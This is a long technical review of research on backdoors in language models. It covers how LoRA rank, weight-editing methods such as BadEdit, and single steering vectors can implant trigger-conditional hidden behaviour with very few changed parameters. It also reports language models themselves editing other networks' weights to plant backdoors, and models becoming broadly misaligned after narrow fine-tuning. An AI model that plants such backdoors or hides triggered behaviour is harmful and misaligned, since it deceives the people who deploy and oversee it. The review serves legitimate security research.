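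Their explanation concerns the early steps of training. When LoRA training starts, the matrix $B$ is zero and $A$ is random, so the first updates can use only the features of the input that $A$ lets through. Liang and colleagues express this with the neural tangent kernel, $K(x, x')$, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. For a single layer they derive

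$$K_{\text{LoRA}}(x,x') = K_{\text{full}}(x,x') + \phi(x)^\top (A^\top A - I)\,\phi(x'),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's input. Because $A$ has only $k$ rows, $A^\top A$ is zero in all but $k$ directions. With the usual starting values it stays below one in the remaining directions too, so the added term can only reduce the effect of a training step on the example itself. A backdoor needs the triggered examples to move the model in a way that barely disturbs its ordinary answers, and Liang and colleagues argue that a lower rank leaves fewer directions in which this can happen. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network whose kernel stays constant during training. It also uses the plain product $BA$, without the multiplier that normally shrinks as the rank grows.

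By the same argument, low rank should make a model more vulnerable to poisoning that flips labels at random, because such poisoning has to change the model's ordinary answers. Liang and colleagues found this on a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, where performance on poisoned data dropped significantly once the rank fell below about 16.

Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *LoRA Users Beware*. They inserted a token, such as a date, into training texts so that it correlated with one label, then tested whether the fine-tuned model relied on it. The project page reports that a rank-one adapter learned to use the token as a shortcut. In a test with 25,000 texts, the base model assigned 14,003 to class 0 and 10,997 to class 1. After training with a date tied to class 0, the model put 24,686 in class 0, and after training with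 a date tied to class 1, it put 24,488 in class 1. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* reports experiments with the same attack on three model families and four datasets. The conference abstract of *LoRA Users Beware* states that the more economical the LoRA setup, the more vulnerable the model is to "aggressive attacks".

A thesis by Mateos Salles on the same attack describes the effect of rank as non-monotonic. Higher rank increased the model's reliance on the injected token when the corruption was light, but made the model more robust when the corruption was aggressive. "Light" seems to refer to how little the attacker adds to each sample, since one light condition modified every training sample. Lelle's trigger and the punctuation string are light in this sense, and both studies found that a higher rank helped the attacker, which agrees with the thesis's result for light corruption.

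The tasks also differ in a way that could matter more than the amount of corruption. In the token attack, the inserted token agrees with the correct label, so an adapter can lower its training error by relying on the token alone, which might be the easiest solution for a very small adapter. Lelle's poisoned examples contradict the other training data, so the adapter has to learn the classification task from 546 examples and an exception to it from 25. A low-rank adapter may be quick to replace a task with a shortcut but slow to add an exception to it. The rank-one result shows that a rank-one adapter can make a model's answers depend on the presence of a single token, but the behavior was not hidden, because the model's performance degraded as it came to depend on the token.

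### Could represent, or did learn

The rank at which a training run succeeds is only an upper bound on the smallest rank that could represent the behavior:

$$k_{\text{possible}} \;\le\; k_{\text{trained}}(\text{data, steps, learning rate, scale, starting values}).$$

Only the quantity on the right depends on how training went. Lelle kept the data and the number of steps the same at every rank. Liang and colleagues let each run go for up to 10,000 steps but used a learning rate ten times lower for high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning than for low-rank adapters. If anything, the lower rate should have slowed learning of the backdoor at high ranks, so it probably does not explain why those ranks were easier to backdoor.

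Lelle's rank-8 adapters almost certainly did not fail for lack of storage capacity. Given the Qwen model's dimensions, each unit of rank adds about 1.15 million trainable parameters, so a rank-8 adapter has about 9.2 million. At the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured on other Qwen2.5 models, even a rank-1 adapter would hold over 2 million bits, while an arbitrary phrase as long as Lelle's eight-token trigger takes about 130. However, Tan and colleagues trained for far longer. Lelle's runs lasted at most 200 steps of 16 examples each, or fewer than six passes through the data, so the adapters saw poisoned examples only about 140 times. Slower learning early in training at rank 8 would explain the result at least as well as a shortage of capacity.

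Starting values give cleaner evidence because they don't affect what an adapter can represent. Liang and colleagues kept the rank fixed and changed the spread of the random numbers in $A$. Smaller starting values made the model more resistant to the backdoor. In one set of runs with 0.15 percent of the data poisoned, average accuracy fell from 91.3 to 88.5 percent as they raised the spread from a third of a reference value to twice it. The 88.5 percent figure varied by more than 6 points between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Chance also played a large part in Lelle's experiments. With 22 poisoned examples at rank 16, attack success averaged 68.9 percent with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, a lower average than with 21 examples.

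The strength of a change can matter more than its rank. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, make this argument about removing backdoors. LoRA fine-tuning on clean data often leaves an existing backdoor in place, and researchers have usually blamed the low rank. Luong and Chen analyze a simplified case, a single linear layer that sorts inputs into classes. Let $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ be the largest singular value of the original weights, $\sigma_\Delta$ the largest singular value of the adapter's change and $s$ the multiplier on that change. On a triggered input, the backdoor gives the wrong label a lead proportional to $\rho_{\text{bd}}\,\sigma_{\text{pre}}$. The adapter pushes back by at least $s(\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}})\,\sigma_\Delta$ in the same units. Here $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ measures how well the change supports the correct label on a clean input, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$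 limits how much the trigger can alter that support. If the support outweighs the disturbance, the correct label wins when

$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

Rank does not appear in the condition. A rank-one change in the right direction is enough if it is strong enough, while a high-rank change that is too weak fails. When Luong and Chen measured adapters on BERT and RoBERTa models, the largest singular values of the changes were far below those of the original weights. Implanting a backdoor has the same structure, since the payload must overcome the normal answer's lead $m$. The result covers one linear layer, so we can infer little from it about how many layers must act together in a real model.

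A direct way to separate the rank needed to represent a backdoor from the rank needed to learn it would be to take a working rank-16 backdoor, keep only its few strongest singular directions and measure attack success again. If the backdoor survived at rank 4, then rank 4 would be enough to represent it, even if training a rank-4 adapter from scratch failed. The experiment seems worthwhile because David and colleagues were able to compress higher-rank mathematics adapters.

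### Rank one against rank 32, without a trigger

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a rank-one adapter with rank-32 adapters in a study of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, using either a single rank-one adapter, following an earlier design by Edward Turner and colleagues, or rank-32 adapters on all the matrices that LoRA targeted. At regular points during training, Rao and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model grade them for alignment and coherence.

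Both the rank-one and rank-32 versions became misaligned. Rao and colleagues show the rates only in plots, and several settings changed along with the rank. The scale was 256 for the rank-one adapter and 64 for the rank-32 adapter, so the multiplier $a/k$ was 256 and 2 respectively. The rank-one version also had twice the learning rate. Its single direction could therefore be very strong, which Luong and Chen's condition would favor. The experiment is good evidence that one direction can shift a model's general behavior, but it is weak evidence of how much a higher rank adds.

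This result is even weaker evidence about backdoors, because the behavior has no trigger. The model misbehaves on ordinary questions, so the adapter does not have to distinguish between kinds of input. A rank-one adapter that pushes every input by a similar amount is close to a steering vector, and $v$ matters very little. Rao and colleagues also found that the behavior depended on superficial features of the data. Training on about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and further training on bad advice did not make it misaligned again. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and once the group matched their lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

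### Thirteen numbers for school mathematics

Small adapters also work for harmless skills, and far below the size of ordinary rank-one LoRA. Morris and colleagues replaced the trainable vectors of LoRA with a handful of adjustable numbers. For each matrix $W$, their method, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest singular directions of the original weights and recombines them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

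$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W$, keeping only the $r$ strongest directions, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the $d$ numbers $c_i$. Many matrices can share these numbers, so the smallest possible adapter has one trainable number for the whole model. Even then, the change to each matrix can have rank up to $r$ and alter every entry.

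Training 13 such numbers (26 bytes) by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95 percent. Because the best learning rate changes with the size of the update, Morris and colleagues tried seven rates at each size, averaged three seeds and kept the best rate, which makes the comparison between sizes fairer than one with fixed settings.

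The size of the gain is less clear than those figures suggest. In a table of results for training on harder mathematics problems, the same Qwen model starts at 88.2 percent on GSM8K and reaches 91.8 percent with 13 trained numbers, a gain of under 4 points compared with the 15 reported in the text. The average over all six tests in that table is a better measure. It rose from 40.3 percent to 50.1 with 13 numbers, 53.2 with 196 numbers and 55.2 with full fine-tuning of 7.6 billion weights, so 13 numbers captured about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues took the figures for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from another group's paper, so small differences between those models and the adapters are not reliable.

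Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, did much worse at this size. It reached 83 percent on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 84 percent with 120, compared with 91 and 95 percent for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model absorb every detail of the worked solutions, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. This hypothesis matters for comparisons with backdoors because Lelle, Liang and colleagues, and Rao and colleagues all trained on example answers, and a backdoor might need a higher rank under that kind of training than under another.

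The model probably had most of the skill before fine-tuning. An untrained Qwen model can already solve most GSM8K problems, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Similarly, the small changes made by Kane and colleagues brought out only a habit that the model already had. When a backdoor's payload is something the model can already do, such as answering "benign", a small adapter should be enough, as in fine-tuning generally, and its size is little evidence about hidden behaviors in particular. Detecting the trigger may be new to the model, though. Morris and colleagues did not train a conditional behavior, and 13 numbers shared across a whole model can only reweight fixed mixtures of its existing directions, so their result leaves open whether an adapter that small could learn an arbitrary trigger.

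## How few individual weights have to change?

The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained could still alter every entry of the matrices they acted on. Other researchers have tried to leave as many weights as possible unchanged. Some train only a few chosen weights. Others calculate new values and write them into the model without training, which is called direct editing. The counts they report range from six weights to about 200 million, and much of that variation comes from differences in method and task.

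### Layers as stores of keys and values

Direct editing relies on the idea that some layers work like a lookup table. The clearest case is the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A model starts by looking up the row for each token in its input, so the token is a key and the row is the value stored under it. If someone changes the row for one rare token, a text classifier gives exactly the same answers as before on any text without that token. (Some generative models also use the table to score possible next tokens, and in those the change would have a slight effect everywhere.)

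Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, follow earlier work in treating the MLP of each layer as a similar store, with approximate matching instead of exact lookup. The neurons' values at one position in the text form a list $k$, which is the key. The MLP's second matrix $W$ turns the key into the layer's output:

$$v = Wk.$$

For example, in the sentence "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", the key represents "CEO of Apple", and the value carries the information that leads the model to "Tim Cook".

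On this account, changing a stored fact means changing $W$ so that one key $k^*$ retrieves a new value $v^*$ and all other keys retrieve roughly what they did before:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,k^* = v^*, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,k \approx Wk \ \text{ for other keys } k.$$

On this account, a backdoor is one more key-value pair, with the trigger as the key and a push toward the payload as the value. Adding one pair takes only a rank-one change to $W$, but that change usually alters every entry, so the account predicts a low-rank change rather than a small number of changed weights.

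Triggers also differ from facts because they have to work in the middle of any text, and the surrounding words change the neurons' values at the trigger. Li and colleagues therefore use several pairs for one backdoor, which can raise the rank of the change but doesn't increase the number of weights it alters.

### One word's vector and a thousand weights

In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) changed only the embedding row of one rare word in BERT, which is 768 numbers, or about 0.0007 percent of the model's 110 million weights. They report that the backdoor almost never failed on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or comparing two sentences, and that accuracy on ordinary test sets stayed the same. The change can be this small partly because the trigger word already has its own row, so the model doesn't need to learn to detect it.

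*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by adjusting weights by hand. The edited image classifiers had attack success rates of at least 96 percent and lost less than 3 percent of their accuracy.

In *Neural Network Surgery*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested how the number of changed weights affects a backdoor. They trained BERT film-review classifiers to label negative reviews as positive when a rare token appeared. The initial model had 93.6 percent clean accuracy on IMDB, a set of long reviews. The table gives results for several ways of limiting changes to the weights.

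| Weights allowed to change | Number changed | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 110 million | 100% | 93.3% | 0.697 |
| Random selection | 1 million | 100% | 93.5% | 0.910 |
| Random selection | 100,000 | 55.8% | 65.7% | 0.143 |
| All, with a penalty on change | 45.1 million | 99.2% | 93.5% | 0.882 |
| All, with a stronger penalty | 22.2 million | 11.2% | 91.8% | 0.758 |
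| Selection made during training | 1,000 | 100% | 93.5% | 0.941 |

Consistency is the correlation between a model's scores on individual examples before and after the change. A value of 1 means the model got the same reviews right and wrong as before. Training all the weights barely changed overall accuracy but changed which reviews the model got right.

The number of weights that had to change depended heavily on how they were chosen. A well-chosen thousand worked perfectly, while random selection worked with a million weights but not with a hundred thousand. Zhang and colleagues tried nothing smaller than a thousand, so the true minimum could be lower.

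Describing such a small change requires recording which weights changed as well as their values. Specifying 1,000 positions among 110 million takes about 18 bits per weight, slightly more than the 16 bits for each value. Positions and values together would fit in a little over 4 kilobytes.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect fewer side effects from smaller changes. They consider a perceptron, a single unit with $d$ inputs, in which $m$ weights may change. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the unit can label in every possible way. Under some technical conditions,

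$$m \le \text{VC} \le 2(m+1)\log_2\!\left(\frac{ed}{m+1}\right),$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. With a million inputs and 1,000 changeable weights, the upper limit is about 22,800, compared with about a million if every weight can change. So a small change can alter the unit's response to fewer patterns. The result covers one unit, and it doesn't limit how badly the change disturbs those patterns. On a second set of reviews, SST-2, a model with 22 million changed weights had a consistency of 0.984, while the model with 1,000 changed weights had 0.920. The first model's backdoor was less reliable, at 92 percent, but the comparison shows that fewer changed weights don't always mean fewer side effects.

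### BadEdit

BadEdit, published in March 2024, applied the key-value idea to larger, generative models. Li and colleagues edited the MLP's second matrix in three neighboring layers of GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Each backdoor required 15 examples and a copy of each with the trigger added. On a review sentiment task, the attack success rate was 100 percent in both models.

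The edit hardly changed GPT2-XL's ordinary ability. On an unrelated test of conversational question answering, the edited model answered 44.3 percent of questions exactly right, compared with 44.5 percent before the edit. Fine-tuning the whole model on 67,349 examples instead made the backdoor work 99.3 percent of the time, but lowered the score on the unrelated test to 31.6 percent.

The paper reports 31 million changed weights for GPT2-XL and 200 million for GPT-J, or about 2 and 3 percent of each model. These counts match the full size of the three edited matrices, each 1,600 by 6,400 in GPT2-XL, so they would be the same for a simpler or more complicated backdoor. The edits are much smaller when measured by rank. Each of the 30 or fewer examples adds at most one direction, so the change to each GPT2-XL matrix has a rank of at most 30, out of a possible 1,600.

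BadEdit needs only 15 examples of the payload, but to avoid disturbing what the model already stores, it also uses statistics that other researchers had collected from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

The edits also worked on Falcon-7B and on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Attack success ranged from 91.6 to 100 percent across four tasks, and the largest reported loss of clean accuracy was about 3 percent. Newer models may be harder to edit. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li, Liu and colleagues tested recent open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found that weight-editing attacks had less effect than on earlier models, and that Qwen models were more resistant to BadEdit. This doesn't prove that newer models need a larger change, since a method designed around older models may make the wrong change.

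### Language models as weight editors

In November 2026, two groups had language models edit the weights of other networks. Wang and colleagues gave the editing model a network's weights and a description of the backdoor they wanted, but no examples from the task and no way to run the network or compute gradients. The table compares the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most successful of the five editors, with those for ordinary training on poisoned data. The attack success rate was 100 percent in every row except the two marked with an asterisk.

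| Network and starting point | Method | Weights changed | Share changed | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fully fine-tuned | Poisoned full fine-tuning | 493,250,673 | 99.84% | 94.79% → 94.02% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, LoRA fine-tuned | Poisoned LoRA | 477,539,617 | 96.66% | 95.35% → 94.86% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, not fine-tuned | Direct edit | 352,228 | 0.07% | 72.70% → 73.40% |
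| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fully fine-tuned | Direct edit | 119,300 | 0.02% | 94.79% → 94.50% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, LoRA fine-tuned | Direct edit | 564,740 | 0.11% | 95.35% → 95.16% |
| Small digit classifier | Poisoned fine-tuning* | 214,748 | 91.33% | 94.99% → 95.19% |
| Small digit classifier | Direct edit | 6 | under 0.01% | 94.99% → 94.99% |
| ResNet-18 photo classifier | Poisoned fine-tuning* | 11,183,562 | over 99.99% | 91.96% → 90.67% |
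| ResNet-18 photo classifier | Direct edit | 83,407 | 0.75% | 91.96% → 90.53% |

The five Qwen rows are for one language model with about 494 million weights, which sorts news articles into four categories. A trigger word at the end of an article made the model choose "Sports". The digit classifier has about 235,000 weights and recognizes handwritten digits. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and sorts small photographs into ten classes. In both image classifiers, the trigger was a small white square in the lower right corner. After poisoned training, the trigger worked on 99.8 percent of triggered digits and 94.6 percent of triggered photographs.

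For the same model, trigger and payload, training changes 97 to 100 percent of the weights and direct edits change 0.02 to 0.11 percent. The backdoor therefore does not need most of the changes that training makes. Training changes almost every weight because nothing in the procedure restricts it to fewer.

The edited ResNet-18 classifier lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, but the one trained on poisoned data lost 1.3, so the loss also counts less against direct editing than it first appears.

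None of the edit sizes is a minimum. All five editors planted the digit backdoor with a 100 percent success rate and no measurable loss of accuracy. Astra changed six weights and the other four changed between 913 and 8,475, so the largest edit was about 1,400 times the size of the smallest. A smaller edit can also be much easier to notice. On ResNet-18, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got full attack success with 29,769 changed weights, about a third of Astra's number, but accuracy fell to 69.5 percent and the classifier put 24.4 percent of ordinary photographs from other classes into the target class.

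A larger edit didn't guarantee success either. Astra was the only editor that planted the Qwen backdoor. Tencent's Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights, about 95 times as many as Astra, but its trigger worked on only 1 percent of articles. Wang and colleagues examined the edited models without complete records of the attempts, so their results don't show how often an editor would succeed.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, used a single DeepSeek model to make 18 edits across three models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. The payload was again a label, this time the sentiment of a review. Seventeen of the edits were in the last layer, and one was in a middle layer of a Qwen model. Seventeen of the 18 were dense, low-rank changes to an MLP's second matrix. One rank-one change to SmolLM3-3B altered 22.47 million of the matrix's 22.54 million entries.

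The other edit rewrote a single neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, changing 6,144 weights, or 0.0005 percent of the model. The dense edit to SmolLM3-3B changed more than 3,600 times as many weights. But because that edit was rank-one, it had only about 13,000 free parameters, about twice the number of weights changed in Llama.

These locations differ from BadEdit's. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, BadEdit worked best between layers 15 and 35 and noticeably worse in the first ten and last five. The trigger's position probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues put the trigger directly before the model's answer, so the last layer can act on it there. BadEdit's triggers could appear anywhere in the input, and an MLP only changes the position it is processing. Attention heads in later layers then have to carry the effect to the end of the text, and few layers remain to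 do this after an edit near the end of the model.

### What drives the count

A dense edit changes a whole matrix, so it changes more weights when the matrix is larger. BadEdit used the same trigger and payload on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, but changed 6.5 times as many weights in GPT-J because its matrices are larger. When an edit changes only one neuron, the number of changed weights grows only with the width of the model, so they make up a smaller share of the total in bigger models.

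Wang and colleagues' results don't isolate the effect of network size, because their three networks also differ in design, task and trigger. ResNet-18 is much smaller than Qwen2.5-0.5B, yet Astra changed a far larger share of its weights. One possible reason is that ResNet-18 applies the same small filters all over a photograph, so a filter that responds to a white square in the corner also responds to white patches elsewhere. The digit classifier has separate weights for each pixel, and handwritten digits rarely reach the corner. Very few weights may be enough when the trigger appears where ordinary inputs are empty.

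Rare words have a similar advantage as triggers in language models. Li and colleagues tried eight triggers on GPT2-XL. For the sentiment task, the rare tokens and words reached 100 percent attack success, while "love" reached 87 percent and "beautiful" 92 percent. With the edit applied in two batches instead of five, "love" worked 6 percent of the time and "beautiful" never did. They suggest that common words are harder to tie to a payload because the model has already learned many uses for them. The edits covered the same three matrices for every trigger, so harder triggers lowered the success rate but did not increase the number of weights edited. All of these triggers are specific words or phrases, so the counts above are poor guides to how many weights would have to change for a condition such as "the user seems to be a government employee", which has no token of its own.

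The payloads are mostly simple too. A classifier chooses from a short list, so the edit only has to raise one label's score above the others. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B choose among four labels by comparing their probabilities, so the backdoor could succeed in their test even if the model would not write "Sports" when generating text freely.

There is little evidence on longer text. BadEdit tested open-ended replies by trying to make the model respond negatively to any topic, starting with "I don't like". The trigger worked about 96 to 97 percent of the time, but BadEdit capped most replies at 30 tokens and judged them by simple checks of sentiment and topic words. The models often continued with more negative text that nobody had specified, which suggests that they used their existing abilities to build on the opening supplied by the edit. After further training on ordinary instructions,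 attack success on these replies fell to between 82 and 84 percent, while a backdoor with a one-word payload stayed above 99 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also modified dialogue systems with 22 million weights, in one case to remove offensive replies. They changed 5 million weights, almost a quarter of the total, compared with 1,000 of BERT's 110 million. This suggests that changing generated text may take more weights than changing labels, but the comparison isn't fair. The dialogue systems were different models, the changes were benign corrections, and the reported results don't show whether a much smaller change would have failed.

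If the payload were text the model could not otherwise produce, the changed parameters would have to store it. An arbitrary 1,000-token passage from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 16,600 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for adapters, that is about 8,300 parameters, not counting any needed to detect the trigger.

Payloads that involve actions are harder still to assess. Li, Liu and colleagues tried to train computer-operating models to run a malicious command after a trigger. LoRA did not implant the backdoor effectively in their 1- to 4-billion-parameter models, although earlier researchers had succeeded with low-rank methods in larger ones. Full fine-tuning with half the examples poisoned worked, but the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models also produced the command on 70 to 100 percent of inputs without the trigger, so the behavior was not well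 hidden. Wang and colleagues mention a newer method, Lazarus, that repurposes a small number of inactive neurons to produce malicious actions in AI agents. If it holds up across models, it would be better evidence about complex payloads than any of the label experiments.

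## Can one added vector produce a behavior that depends on a trigger?

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) created a backdoor by training a single steering vector that made a model take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and play it safe otherwise. The vector is the same for every input, so the original model must be detecting the trigger.

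### Adapters that learn one direction

The group was studying out-of-context reasoning, in which fine-tuning on one kind of example changes a model's answers to different kinds of questions. In one task, the model learned to choose the riskier of two options. A typical question offered one internet meme that would certainly get 100 likes and another that would get either 1,000 or none. Afterwards, the model also described itself as risk-taking, although no training example had asked it about itself. In two other tasks, the model learned facts about a city or a mathematical function known only by a codename, and then had to identify the city or function.

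The group trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLPs of Gemma 3 12B, which has about 12 billion weights. They adapted either every layer (roughly 170 million trainable parameters) or one matrix in a single layer (about 1.2 million). On the risk task, a single-layer adapter placed between about layers 20 and 30 did as well as the all-layer adapter. On the codename tasks, the all-layer adapter almost completely failed the out-of-context test, while the single-layer adapter did well on functions and had some success on cities. The group thinks the larger adapter probably overfitted its training examples.

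A rank-64 adapter can add a different mixture of 64 vectors at every token. To find out what their adapter added, the researchers took the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then compared the vectors it added at all 40 positions. The absolute value of the cosine between each pair was almost always close to 1, so the adapter was using about one direction out of a possible 64, even on text unrelated to its training.

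This doesn't quite show that the adapter added a constant vector, because the absolute value of a cosine ignores both length and sign. An adapter that added three times a vector at one token and subtracted it at another would also pass this test. The published comparison also leaves out the backdoor task, where a varying strength would matter most. The group ran a better test by replacing the adapter with a constant steering vector, the average of the vectors it had added. On the function task, these averages matched the adapters in early layers, though they varied more and generalized less well.

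The researchers then froze all the weights and trained steering vectors directly. Each vector had 3,840 numbers, the width of Gemma 3 12B and 1/320 of the single-layer adapter's parameter count. On the three tasks without a backdoor, the vectors did as well as the adapters or better. On the codename tasks, however, the researchers' software added the vector only at the codename. The condition was in the software, so those results don't show that a constant vector can produce conditional behavior.

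### The same vector with and without the trigger

The backdoor task is a better test. The group trained the model to choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe option otherwise, and tried four triggers. They added the vector at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present. On new questions of the same kind, both the adapter and the vector reached about 1.0 accuracy.

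The vector could not have done this by favoring one letter, because the risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B. It also could not have changed how the model processed the trigger. Information in this kind of model flows only forward through the text, so a change at the last token does not affect activations at earlier tokens.

Constant vectors often have effects that vary with the input. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for mathematics at the last layer of a Qwen model. It mostly raised the probability of the word "To", mostly at the start of an answer, because a fixed push matters only where a token is already close to being the most likely. A backdoor could work similarly. If the trigger already made the original model slightly more likely to choose risky options, a constant push toward safety could make it choose safe options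 on ordinary prompts but still choose risky ones on triggered prompts.

### How a constant vector can redirect attention

Wang, Engels and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which runs through attention. In an attention head, the last token produces a query $q$, and each token $j$ in the text produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head gives token $j$ a share of attention $a_j$ that depends on how well its key matches the query, then outputs the values weighted by those shares:

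$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. Adding a vector $s$ to the last token's activations changes its query to roughly $q + W_Q s$, where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces queries. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$, the ratio of their new shares is

$$\frac{a'_i}{a'_j} = \frac{a_i}{a_j}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q s)\cdot(k_i - k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

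The effect of the same vector therefore depends on which keys a text contains. Two papers on steering derive this more generally. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) states that a vector added to queries alters attention only if it shifts some tokens' scores more than others, and *DISCO* (2025) proves that attention moves toward tokens whose keys align with the added vector.

In the proposed backdoor mechanism, the trigger's key happens to align with $W_Q s$, so the last token attends much more to the trigger. The trigger's value, which the original model computed, happens to point in a direction that later layers treat as a preference for risk. The head copies that value to the last token, and the model chooses the risky option. Without the trigger, no token has such a key or value. The proposal doesn't explain why the model then chooses the safe option, but the vector's direct effect on later layers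 could account for it.

For example, suppose the last token gives 1 percent of its attention to the trigger, and the vector raises the trigger's score by 5 relative to every other token. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the trigger's share rises to 60 percent. Without the trigger, all the scores shift by about the same amount, so the shares barely change.

Training could choose any vector and use any attention head in any later layer, so it only had to find one head, or a few heads together, where the trigger's value was useful. This makes the two coincidences that the account seems to require, one in the key and one in the value, less unlikely.

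### The query-patching test

The researchers tested the attention part of this explanation by activation patching. They ran the model with and without the vector, then replaced the last token's queries in the steered run with those from the unsteered run. They replaced the queries in every layer from a starting layer to the final one, and varied the starting layer. When they replaced the queries in all the layers, the backdoor stopped working, as measured by the difference in score between the correct and incorrect answers. They describe this as preliminary evidence.

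The test is good evidence that the backdoor needs altered queries, and it counts against the simpler explanation that a constant push flips a choice that was already close. It doesn't show that the last token attends specifically to the trigger, or that the trigger's value points toward risk. The patch may also have broken something other than trigger detection. To pick an option, the model has to connect a preference for risk with a letter, and the vector might change attention to do this whether or not there is a trigger. Running the same patch on the vector for the ordinary risk task, which has no trigger, would help to show whether the altered queries are needed for detecting the trigger or for choosing the letter.

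Other steering vectors rely much less on changes in attention. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that control whether a model refuses requests. When they held every attention share at its unsteered value, the effect fell by only 8.83 percent on average across three models. Sinii and colleagues likewise found that a vector added just before the last layer of their Qwen model worked mainly through the MLP and left attention patterns largely intact. These vectors shift a model's behavior in general, without a trigger. Redirected attention may therefore make the backdoor vector conditional, but the models and tasks differ so much that the comparison is only suggestive.

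### What the backdoor result leaves open

Both the vector and the adapter failed the out-of-distribution test, which asked the model whether it had a backdoor. The trained models answered less accurately than the original one. Since the much larger adapter failed too, the failure is not evidence that a vector is too small. The test didn't try the trigger on new kinds of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trigger would still work outside two-option questions, for instance when the model gives financial advice in free text.

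A reader of *Interim Research Report*, an earlier forum post on the same experiments, suggested why the self-report test failed. Admitting to a backdoor sounds unsafe, so training the model to play safe without the trigger may also have trained it to deny having one. The researchers replied that the test had also failed when they trained the model to behave normally without the trigger.

That variant matters more for hidden behavior than the main experiment does, because a well-hidden backdoor would leave ordinary choices unchanged. If a model plays safe on every ordinary question, anyone who compares it with the original could notice the change. According to the forum post, accuracy on held-out questions was "much worse" in this variant, perhaps partly because the original model's choices are harder to reproduce than a simple rule to play safe. The near-perfect result comes from the main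 experiment, which is the easier version of the task.

The evidence also covers only one model and one task with a single-letter answer. The forum post describes a set of 288 risk questions with a fifth held out. If the backdoor runs used the same split, the accuracy of 1.0 was measured on about 58 questions for each trigger.

### Vectors recovered from rank-one adapters

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested the smaller footprint on more models, but without triggers. Behavioral self-awareness means that a model can describe a habit it acquired in fine-tuning. They trained Gemma 2 9B to make risky choices, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B to play a game in which it tries to make the other player say a secret word. They then asked each model about its behavior. The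 table gives the share of answers that correctly described the habit.

| What the researchers added | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game ("ring") | Word game ("spring") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rank adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-one adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-one adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

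The rank-one adapter matched the larger one on the first two tasks but fell short by 6 and 12 points on the word game. Bozoukov and colleagues attribute this gap to the game's greater complexity. The rank-one figures come from the best single layer in each case, which slightly favors that adapter. Its scale $a$ was 256, giving a multiplier $a/k$ of 256, compared with 1 or less for the all-layer adapter. As in the comparison by Rao and colleagues, a single direction did well when it could be very strong.

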